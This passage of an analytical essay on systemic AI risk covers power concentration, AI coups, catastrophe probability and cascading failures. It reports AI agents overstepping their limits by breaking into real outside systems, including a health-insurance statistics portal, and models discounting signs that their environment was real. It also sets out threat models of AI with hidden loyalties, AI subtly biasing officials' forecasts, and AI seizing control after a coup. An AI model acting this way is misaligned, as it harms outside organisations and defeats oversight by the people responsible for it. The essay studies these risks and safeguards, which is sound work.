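Leaders could also gain power gradually, as organizations adopt AI for ordinary reasons. A company may replace engineers with AI to work faster, and an agency may automate its offices to answer letters sooner. Both changes leave fewer people who could object to a later decision. Something similar has already happened on a small scale at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review declined even though nobody was trying to avoid scrutiny.

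Cheap AI labour would also let governments make fuller use of powers they already have. Many laws go largely unenforced because officials lack the time to investigate every breach. If AI could do so, a government could enforce minor rules more strictly against its critics than against its friends.

80,000 Hours is also concerned that if AI can do most jobs, more income will go to the owners of AI and other capital and less to workers. No company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and no country earns more than a quarter. A company that supplied much of the world's labour could earn many times that 1%, and could then influence governments by ordinary means such as lobbying, investment and threats to move elsewhere.

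Governments' incentives might change too. Healthy, educated and reasonably content citizens work productively, pay taxes and seldom rebel, so governments have reasons to look after them apart from winning their votes. If a government collects 80% of its revenue from workers, and neglecting them reduces their output by a tenth, it loses about 8% of its revenue. If workers supply only 5% of the revenue and AI companies supply most of the rest, it loses 0.5% from the same neglect.

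Forethought compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil or mineral revenue to become less accountable to their citizens. The comparison suggests a danger that can be avoided. Norway has earned a lot from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. AI revenue may therefore be more dangerous in countries with weak courts and parliaments.

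80,000 Hours also describes a fictional future in which a company, Apex AI, gains power over the US government without an open coup. The government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all advanced AI development under one council, and Apex supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster and the president gives up. The AI systems are subtly promoting Apex's interests, but outsiders' less advanced models cannot detect this. By 2035 the executives could take control openly but have no need to.

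The scenario is an illustration, and several of its steps could easily fail. For instance, newspapers might investigate the council, or other countries might refuse to depend on its technology. The most convincing part of the scenario is that officials who receive all their forecasts, drafts and risk assessments from one supplier will find it hard to notice a consistent bias, whether or not it is deliberate. This part requires little new technology.

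80,000 Hours also gives reasons to expect power to remain widely spread. Strong competition could give ordinary customers ever better AI, which might narrow differences in ability between people. AI could make government more transparent and help citizens combine their preferences into decisions. Someone who seized one government would still be far from controlling the rest of the world.

### Mistakes with fewer people watching

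Human colleagues can notice honest mistakes as well as refuse unlawful orders. When AI agents do the work and few people watch, mistakes may go unnoticed for longer. In 2026 several developers discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It did so after failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

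Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released by the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government was slow to respond, but OpenAI had taken 83 days to tell it anything. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the prime minister's frustration.

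OpenAI was also slow to react when its agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have acted sooner to prevent the break-in.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models entered real outside systems while Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had removed the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

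Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the cases. The fourth had happened in January, but the company discovered it only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A person reading one record a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need roughly 4,500 years to read them all. Anthropic instead used an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million records and had Claude review them. It found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

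Using AI is probably the only practical way to check the models' conduct, but the company was relying on one of its own models to do it. If that model shared a blind spot with the models it reviewed, it might miss the same problems they did.

A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows that the configuration error is only part of the explanation. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 attempts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed the incidents known by the end of August on poor operational security and two faults in the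 models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

None of these incidents endangered a whole society, but they are relevant to systemic risk because a controller can run the same faulty model in a very large number of places before anybody notices the fault. The delay is therefore more worrying than the damage. A human employee who broke into a government website might have boasted, confessed or made a colleague suspicious. OpenAI's agent left a record among billions of others, and the company took almost two months to note it.

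The incidents also count slightly against the idea of perfectly obedient AI workers. These agents did things their developers had not wanted, so a plotter could not fully rely on such agents either. Forethought replies that people may still attempt a coup with AI they wrongly believe is loyal. The attempt might succeed at first and then leave the AI in control instead of the plotter.

### Findings that only a few people hold

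In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI learned of weaknesses in internet security that almost nobody else knew about. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed and fixing individual programs cannot remove them.

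The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

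Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. The later findings concern cryptography that people depend on, and publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone had time to replace it.

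Secrecy is therefore reasonable, but it forces everyone else to take the companies' word. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya may depend on the affected cryptography without being able to check how serious the problem is or how much time there is to respond. Partial disclosure can also cause harm when outsiders cannot check it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets.

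This is the closest real example so far of what Forethought calls exclusive access. Unlike the plotters in its scenarios, the companies reported what they had found and urged people to protect themselves. But that was largely their choice. A less scrupulous company might have kept quiet and looked for a way to exploit the weaknesses, and outsiders would have had little chance of knowing.

Competition might have limited how long such a secret stayed valuable. Two companies independently made such discoveries within months of each other, and the joint statement warns that American laboratories are not alone in doing this research. A company that hid a weakness would have to expect a competitor to find and report it. This supports the view that rivals restrain each other, but it does not help if the first company needs only a few weeks to do the damage.

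### Safeguards inside AI projects

Forethought proposes other safeguards to replace the restraint that human staff now provide. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or plant hidden loyalties in AI. Armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person would command enough automated weapons to stage a coup. For example, large groups of weapons might need orders from several officials, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

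Rules of this kind need enforcement that works even against a chief executive. Forethought's suggestions include:

- different human teams for different stages of a model's development, with several people reviewing all the code;
- permission from more than one person before anybody can use a version of the model without safeguards;
- a digital fingerprint of each finished model, kept in several safe places, so that inspectors can tell if anyone has altered it;
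- outside auditors who can examine the model's inner workings and training data for hidden loyalties;
- protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

Companies would also tell legislators from all major parties what their strongest systems can do, including systems used only internally. They would share dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, so that no one person has sole use of them.

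AI workers could provide some of the restraint themselves. A Future of Life Institute podcast with Davidson includes a proposal that they follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, so that an AI workforce would contain potential informers, as a human one does. But this could produce many false alarms. If AI workers handled a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in a thousand, somebody would have to investigate 1,000 innocent cases daily. It is also hard to say how AI should act when the law is unclear. Forethought considers letting a committee decide, but warns that if AI systems always deferred to the committee, it could use them to seize power.

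Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that secretly controlling perhaps a tenth of an army's AI systems would be enough to seize power if the other nine tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. So it may not be safe to design military AI that stops when it is unsure. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it appears to, because if five companies each supplied a fifth of the robots, one dishonest company would control twice Davidson's tenth. Stopping that company would require other robots, or human soldiers, that could and would resist.

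A leader who wants power may also try to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought expects some safeguards to survive, because a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms on its own and because other powerful people would lose influence without them. It also expects that many leaders would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years removing obstacles. This seems plausible for a company executive with a board and rivals, but it is less reassuring about a popular president, who may be able to replace the officials who enforce the safeguards.

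Outsiders already inspect AI companies, but on terms that the companies largely set. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of Anthropic's latest risk report based solely on that report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced deeper access for independent evaluators. The episode in August suggests that such access is valuable, because Anthropic found the January break-in only while preparing records for an outsider to read.

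## Why does more reach per actor raise the risk to everyone?

If one person has enough reach to hurt a great many others, everyone's safety depends on the least responsible person with that much reach. Most small groups that have a capable AI model will never harm anyone, but nobody could examine all of them the way outside reviewers can examine the work of a few leading AI companies.

### One actor is enough

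Suppose that *N* people or groups could each do great harm, and that each has the same small probability *p* of doing so in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table uses *p* = 0.0001, or one chance in 10,000 a year.

| Capable actors | Chance of great harm in one year | Chance in ten years |
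|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

The same arithmetic makes large conspiracies hard to keep secret.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) estimated how long a civilisation could last if many of its members had the means to end it. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of doing so in any year, the chance of disaster reaches one half after roughly 0.7 / (*N* × *p*) years, so ten times as many capable people means a tenth of the time. To estimate *N*, Sotos counted scientists with at least five publications on genetic techniques in eight years, and found at most 179,765. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance of disaster would reach one half after about 39 years, or about 390 years if each had a one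 in a hundred million chance.

Nobody has measured *p*, and the count depends on there being a civilisation-ending technique that all these scientists could use, which no one has yet described. Novices failed at harmless laboratory work in 2025, which suggests how large an assumption this is. The calculation is more useful for showing how small *p* must be for a large *N* to be tolerable.

### Ability and intent

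Real actors differ greatly in how likely they are to do harm, but this changes the total risk very little, because when the probabilities are small the risk depends almost entirely on their sum. If each of 1,000 actors independently has a 0.01% chance of doing great harm, the total risk is about 9.5%. If 999 of them are harmless and the last has a 10% chance, the risk is 10%. The remedy differs, though, since in the second case the police need to find one person rather than watch a thousand. The number of people who use a powerful model is also a poor measure of danger, because a million law-abiding users may add less risk than one fanatic.

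An actor's *p* is the product of the chances that the actor wants to do great harm, tries in a given year, and succeeds. If one capable actor in 1,000 wants to do great harm, half of those try in a given year, and a fifth of attempts succeed, *p* is 0.0001. Fear of punishment reduces the share who try, while police work and technical defences reduce the share who succeed. AI can increase the danger even if it creates no new capable actors. If it raised the success rate from a fifth to four fifths and changed nothing else, the yearly risk from 1,000 capable actors would rise from 9.5% to about 33%.

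People disagree about how rare the wish to do great harm is among those who could do it. A forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people and groups would be motivated if it became widely available. Others think it has been rare because few people want a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive without sufficient means, but we can't infer from one cult how many others are in the same position. Today's experts may also be a misleading guide to how people who rely on AI would behave. The experts spent years in laboratories where colleagues could notice odd behaviour, and someone who gets the same reach from an AI model in a month would skip that period.

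Rebecca Hersman, a former head of a US defence agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, think the debate focuses too much on lone individuals. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes their warning that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". A mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More* partly supports them. If a biological attack requires many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

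Suppose a task has ten steps, and a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each one while a weak actor has a 30% chance. The strong actor would succeed 35% of the time, but if 1,000 weak actors tried, there would be only a 0.6% chance that any of them succeeded. If AI or laboratory robots reduced the ten steps to three, the strong actor's chance would rise to 73%, and about 27 of the weak actors would succeed. So even if Hersman and Nelson are right about the present, they may be wrong about a future in which machines do most of the steps.

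The assumption of independence can fail in either direction. A first attack might inspire imitators, or it might frighten governments into building defences that stop the next one. The actors' chances may also all depend on the same unknown, such as whether a cheap weapon of mass destruction is physically possible. Suppose there is an even chance that it is. If it is, each actor has a *p* of 0.0002, and if it isn't, *p* is zero for everyone. The average is still 0.0001, and the risk from 1,000 actors is still about 9%. But the risk from 100,000 actors is 50% rather than near certainty, because there is still an even chance that the weapon is impossible. People who doubt that Nielsen's recipes for ruin exist can therefore accept the formula and still reject its most alarming results.

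### Rare but very large harms

The formula treats all great harms as equal, but one may be a thousand times worse than another. Some quantities, such as people's heights, stay close to their average. Others have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large cases account for much of the total. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) illustrate the difference in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. If American heights kept their present average but had the same kind of distribution as city populations, about 10,000 Americans would be as tall as a giraffe.

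Death tolls from terrorist attacks have a heavy tail. In the records that Clauset and colleagues studied, which began in 1968, a deadly attack killed about four people on average, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749. The largest attacks fitted the same power law as smaller ones, in which the frequency of attacks that kill *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power of about −2.4. Under this law, attacks that kill at least 100 people make up only about 4% of those that kill at least ten, but cause around 40% of that group's deaths.

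Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the New York attack was a freak. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and fitted curves to the rest. In one version, each attack had a 0.0027% chance of being at least that deadly. Putting attacks in place of actors in the formula gives

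1 − (1 − 0.000027)¹³²⁷⁴ ≈ 30%.

Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve, and the data could not show which was right. They concluded that an attack of this size was not statistically surprising. They put the chance of another one between 2012 and 2021 at 4–12% if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000.

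Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, pointed out that Clauset and Woodard's method treats each attack as an independent draw from a distribution that never changes. They also tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. Its 90% confidence intervals should have contained that answer 90% of the time, but in two of the six tests they did so only 64% and 71% of the time, so the published ranges may be too narrow. Clauset and Woodard wrote that it would be foolish to take the assumption of a fixed distribution too strictly. It is also the assumption that AI is most likely to break, and the database contains few chemical or biological attacks to learn from.

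The most harm one actor can do may matter more than the average. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year that kill four people each. If AI made every attack 50% deadlier, 2,000 more people would die each year, and the increase would show in the statistics. If AI instead created a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected increase would be 10,000 deaths a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the statistics would look the same as before. The harm would also come all at once, and hospitals that can treat 1,000 casualties a year for ten years may be unable to treat 10,000 in a day.

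If the historical curve kept its shape as it extended to larger attacks, raising the maximum possible toll from 3,000 deaths to three million would raise the average toll of attacks that kill at least ten people only from about 32 to 35, because the largest attacks would be so rare. The maximum matters much more when the curve's exponent is below 2, because the average then keeps growing as the maximum rises. Clauset and Woodard estimated an exponent of 1.93 for attacks in which attacker and target came from different countries, and for those the same change would raise the average from about 12 deaths to 27. The increase in risk therefore depends heavily on whether new tools help with enormous attacks more than with small ones, as tools for making contagious diseases would.

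### Mistakes by people who mean well

Harm can also come from people who all want to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member judges the step separately and takes it if it seems beneficial, so it happens whenever the most optimistic member approves, even if all the others are opposed. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

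Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each member's estimate of that value is wrong by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. No member is selfish, reckless or biased, but each acts by mistake if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. This is the *p* in the earlier formula. The chance that at least one member acts is 29% with two members, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

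In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few "could do little harm" and imported some for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good. Companies that make open-weight models could face the same problem. If five of them have equally capable models and four decide that release is too dangerous, the fifth can still release its own, and nobody can recall the copies.

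Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should talk to one another, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or accept a group decision. In the example with five judges, a majority vote would reduce the chance of a mistaken act from 58% to about 3%, and would still approve a step with a true value of +1 about 97% of the time. Giving every judge a veto would be much worse, because a single pessimist could then block such a step, and this would happen 58% of the time.

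These figures depend on the judges making independent errors. If all five rely on the same faulty report, they are effectively one judge, and the risk falls back towards 16%. Companies read much of the same research, so the curse is probably weaker than in the simple model.

A more basic objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may have been true historically, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that some extra boldness was useful. This doesn't settle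 when boldness is justified, but the argument for restraint is strongest where a mistake would be severe and permanent. Ellsberg's leak therefore seems a poor guide to whether someone should publish the design of a pathogen.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme form of the worry about capable individuals in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as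 bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most unpopular crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

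Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person could destroy civilisation with such a bomb, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even at great personal cost, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Ease of use and destructiveness can make up for each other. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one successful team would be enough to destroy civilisation.

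Persuasion would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. It might be one, ten, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. If one is enough, 4,000 willing attackers are as dangerous as 8,000. If each tenfold range is equally likely, halving the number makes a difference in only about 7.5% of cases.

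Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had never seen a data series showing small groups doing more damage over time. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years earlier, and Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none. Clauset and Woodard's work gives this view some support, because data from before September 2001 produced a similar estimate of the risk of a very large attack.

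This is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence against a sudden change, since a graph of the deadliest weapons up to 1944 would not have predicted the atomic bomb. In the 2026 hacking campaigns, small groups attacked far more targets than before, but the campaigns have not caused the mass deaths Bostrom has in mind.

Hanson also warns against designing institutions around extreme and unlikely cases, because stronger government has extreme and unlikely dangers too. Bostrom says little about those dangers because he considers them well known. So even if the hypothesis is true, his argument is an incomplete case for surveillance or world government.

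The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. People join it because of what happens to them, and he suggests that totalitarian rule creates many of its members. Intrusive policing could then enlarge the group it was meant to control. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father, so the size of the effect is unknown. Ćirković also finds Bostrom's urn too crude, because engineers build technologies from earlier ones and researchers could therefore map which paths lead to dangerous inventions and avoid them. Bostrom partly anticipates this by allowing that inventors may get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it. But a map accurate enough to help researchers avoid dangerous inventions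 would also help the apocalyptic residual find them.

### Fewer actors, larger mistakes

Reducing *N*, the number of capable actors, lowers the risk. With *p* at 0.0001, going from 1,000 actors to one cuts the yearly chance of great harm from 9.5% to 0.01%. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group can remove the unilateralist's curse by letting one arbitrary member, such as the tallest, decide for everyone, but they add that nothing then protects the group from that person's own errors.

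Suppose a single actor makes the harmful mistake 16% of the time and nobody else is strong enough to undo it. With five equal actors, at least one makes it 58% of the time, but the other four may be able to undo the damage. If they succeed four times out of five, lasting harm occurs only about 12% of the time. Five actors are safer than one as long as the others undo more than about 73% of the mistakes. Rivals can often correct a biased product or a bad economic policy, so several actors may be safer there. The spread of a contagious disease can't be reversed, which favours having as few actors as possible.

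A dominant actor also has more reach, so each of its errors can do more harm. If *p* is 0.0001 for every actor, 1,000 actors who can each harm 1,000 people cause the same expected harm as one actor who can harm a million, which is 100 people a year. The 1,000 actors together cause harm about once every ten years, nearly always to 1,000 people. The single actor causes harm about once every 10,000 years, but to the whole million at once. Society can recover between the smaller disasters and learn from them, but it may not be able to function after the large one.

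The single actor's *p* may not be small either. Sotos estimates that about two people could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one would do it within 50 years would be 63%. Bostrom describes a separate kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. A leader who believes that whoever strikes first will survive may attack out of fear, without wanting to destroy the world. Changing the attitudes of two leaders is probably easier than changing those of 8,000 unknown fanatics. But a controller of frontier AI who feared losing a race could take a dangerous step for a similar reason, and the people best placed to notice the mistake might work for him.

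## How does a failure at one point spread to the rest?

A mistake by one powerful actor, or a successful attack by a small group, endangers everyone only if the damage spreads beyond its first victims. It can spread through common dependence, in which many parties rely on the same supplier, model or component and fail together when it fails. It can also spread through contagion, in which one party's failure causes the next, as in a chain of bank failures. The two need different remedies, because cutting the links between firms stops contagion but doesn't protect firms that all run the same faulty software.

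### A hundred firms and one supplier

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year because their supplier fails. If every firm has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that all 100 firms fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even ten or more failures in one year would happen only about once in 13 million years. If all the firms use the same supplier, the chance that they all fail together is 1%.

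| | 100 separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail together | practically zero | 1% |
| Average harm, if harm grows with the square of joint failures | about 2 | 100 |

The last row assumes that ten failures at once do 100 times as much harm as one. A ratio like this is realistic for essential services. If one hospital closes for a day, ambulances drive to the next one, but if every hospital in the region closes, the ambulances have nowhere to take patients.

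Each firm has little reason to worry about this, because its own risk is 1% in both columns. The shared supplier may be the better choice for each firm, since a large specialist can afford better engineers. But if it failed half as often as the small suppliers, the average harm would still be 50, about 25 times as much as with separate ones. It would have to fail about a fiftieth as often as they do to make up for the joint failures. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) raises the same possibility about AI, which might fail less often than the people it replaces but cause larger accidents, because one failure could bring down a whole interconnected system.

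### CrowdStrike and Optimizely

The American company CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent its Windows customers a routine update with an error that made their computers crash. The incident was an accident and did not involve AI. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Many of them could no longer start properly and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

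The crashes were a case of common dependence, since no customer's computer infected another's. Contagion followed within some of the affected companies. Delta Air Lines' crew-tracking system could not process so many changes at once, so planes stood idle for lack of staff and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other airlines that had lost computers the same morning recovered much sooner.

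Optimizely sells a tool for testing changes to websites. Its customers' pages load a script from the company on every visit, so anyone who can alter the script can alter the page. On 16 November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in the service to add malicious code to the scripts of at least 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN, Zoom and HSBC. The monitoring company Report URI checked 1,611 scripts and found the code in 188 of them, about 12%, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). Report URI first saw the code in the BBC's script at 04:21 UTC. By 21:52, seventeen and a half hours later, only one infected script remained.

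The attacker never had to break into the BBC or CNN. Helme (2026), a researcher at Report URI, writes in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* that a website can be compromised "without its own code or infrastructure ever being breached". Helme also found the malware on Optimizely's main site and login page.

The known harm was small for an attack with such reach. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments, copied card details and tried to take over older iPhones. *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (Krebs, 2026) reports an estimate of about $7,500 in stolen cryptocurrency, or roughly $42 for each organisation affected. The real total is probably higher. Outsiders can't see how many card numbers the attacker copied, and 32 of the infected sites belonged to finance or banking companies, according to *Website management platform Optimizely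 confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites* (Greig, 2026).

Some of the sites had protected themselves with a content security policy, which tells a visitor's browser which outside addresses may supply code to a page. Krebs reports that 24 of the affected sites had a policy that fully blocked the malicious code, while 68 had none and 50 had one that allowed both the code and the theft. One security expert told Greig that the code also couldn't reach card forms hosted by a separate payment company. Two firms with the same supplier can therefore be very differently exposed when it fails.

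So far there is no sign that the attacker used AI. Helme told Krebs that, because of AI, attackers who can run malicious code on a site no longer have difficulty writing it, but he was speaking generally. The attacker rebuilt the code 26 times during the day, but a skilled programmer could have done that without AI. The case shows how far one attacker can get through a shared platform, but not how many more people AI will enable to do the same.

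### Why dense links can help or hurt

Most of what economists know about contagion comes from studying banks. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, argued in a 2009 speech, *Rethinking the financial network*, that connections between banks absorb shocks by sharing each loss among many banks, but only up to a tipping point. Beyond it, the same connections spread losses that the banks are too weak to bear.

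Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a version of this in a mathematical model. In a simplified example, ten banks each have capital of 10, and an eleventh fails, leaving a loss for whichever banks had lent to it. The table shows how many of the ten fail as a result.

| Loss to other banks | All ten lent equal amounts | Each bank lent only to the next in a chain | One bank lent everything and has no ties to the rest |
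|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

When the loss is 45, ten equal lenders lose 4.5 each and survive. In the chain, the first bank uses up its capital of 10 and passes on a loss of 35, the next passes on 25, and so on until the fifth bank absorbs the remaining 5. When the loss is 200, the equal lenders lose 20 each and all fail. The arrangement that was safest against the small loss is now as bad as the chain, and only separation protects most of the banks. Separation does not remove the loss, much of which, in the last column, falls on depositors and the failed banks' other creditors.

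Dense links may have less of an advantage than this suggests. In computer simulations, Eboli, Ozel and colleagues (2022) found that networks with few links and no dominant centre also generally withstand small shocks, contrary to earlier belief.

Direct losses also explain only part of how banking crises spread. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, investors believed it was a party to about $5 trillion of contracts that insure lenders against default. The net payouts came to only about $5 billion, but because nobody knew in advance who would lose, banks hoarded cash and stopped lending to one another. Haldane compared this to the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed fewer than 1,000 people but may have cost up to $100 billion, largely because frightened people stayed at home.

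Common dependence makes contagion worse. Haldane and the zoologist Robert May, quoted in Scientific American, argued that banks can reduce their individual risks by all doing the same thing, but that this maximises the chance of the whole system collapsing. In the example, suppose that all ten banks had also bought the same bad investment, which cut each bank's capital from 10 to 4. They could have safely shared the small loss of 45 before, but now it would bankrupt all ten.

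Software failures differ from bank losses in one respect. Lenders can divide a loss, so each extra lender makes everyone else's share smaller. A faulty or malicious file does not get weaker as it spreads, and the 178th organisation to load Optimizely's script received the same code as the first. More links between computers therefore give little of the protection that more links between banks can give. Having an alternative does help, such as a second payment system that shops can switch to.

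### Accidents that nobody can foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied industrial systems, beginning with the near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some of them will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The systems at risk are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or understand in time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little room for anyone to intervene.

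Either property alone is less dangerous. A university is complex, but if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can predict what would happen if a part failed. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people in health care, many health organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

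Safety measures can add to the problem. According to Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. The CrowdStrike outage was similar, because customers had installed the software to protect their computers and let it update itself so it could respond quickly to new attacks.

It is also hard to reduce complexity and coupling at the same time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that centralising a system makes it simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while decentralising it does the opposite. If a company runs all its services on one AI model, its engineers have only one model to understand, but an error in that model affects every service at once. If it uses agents from ten makers, a fault in one may do less damage, but the agents may affect one another in ways that none of the makers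 tested.

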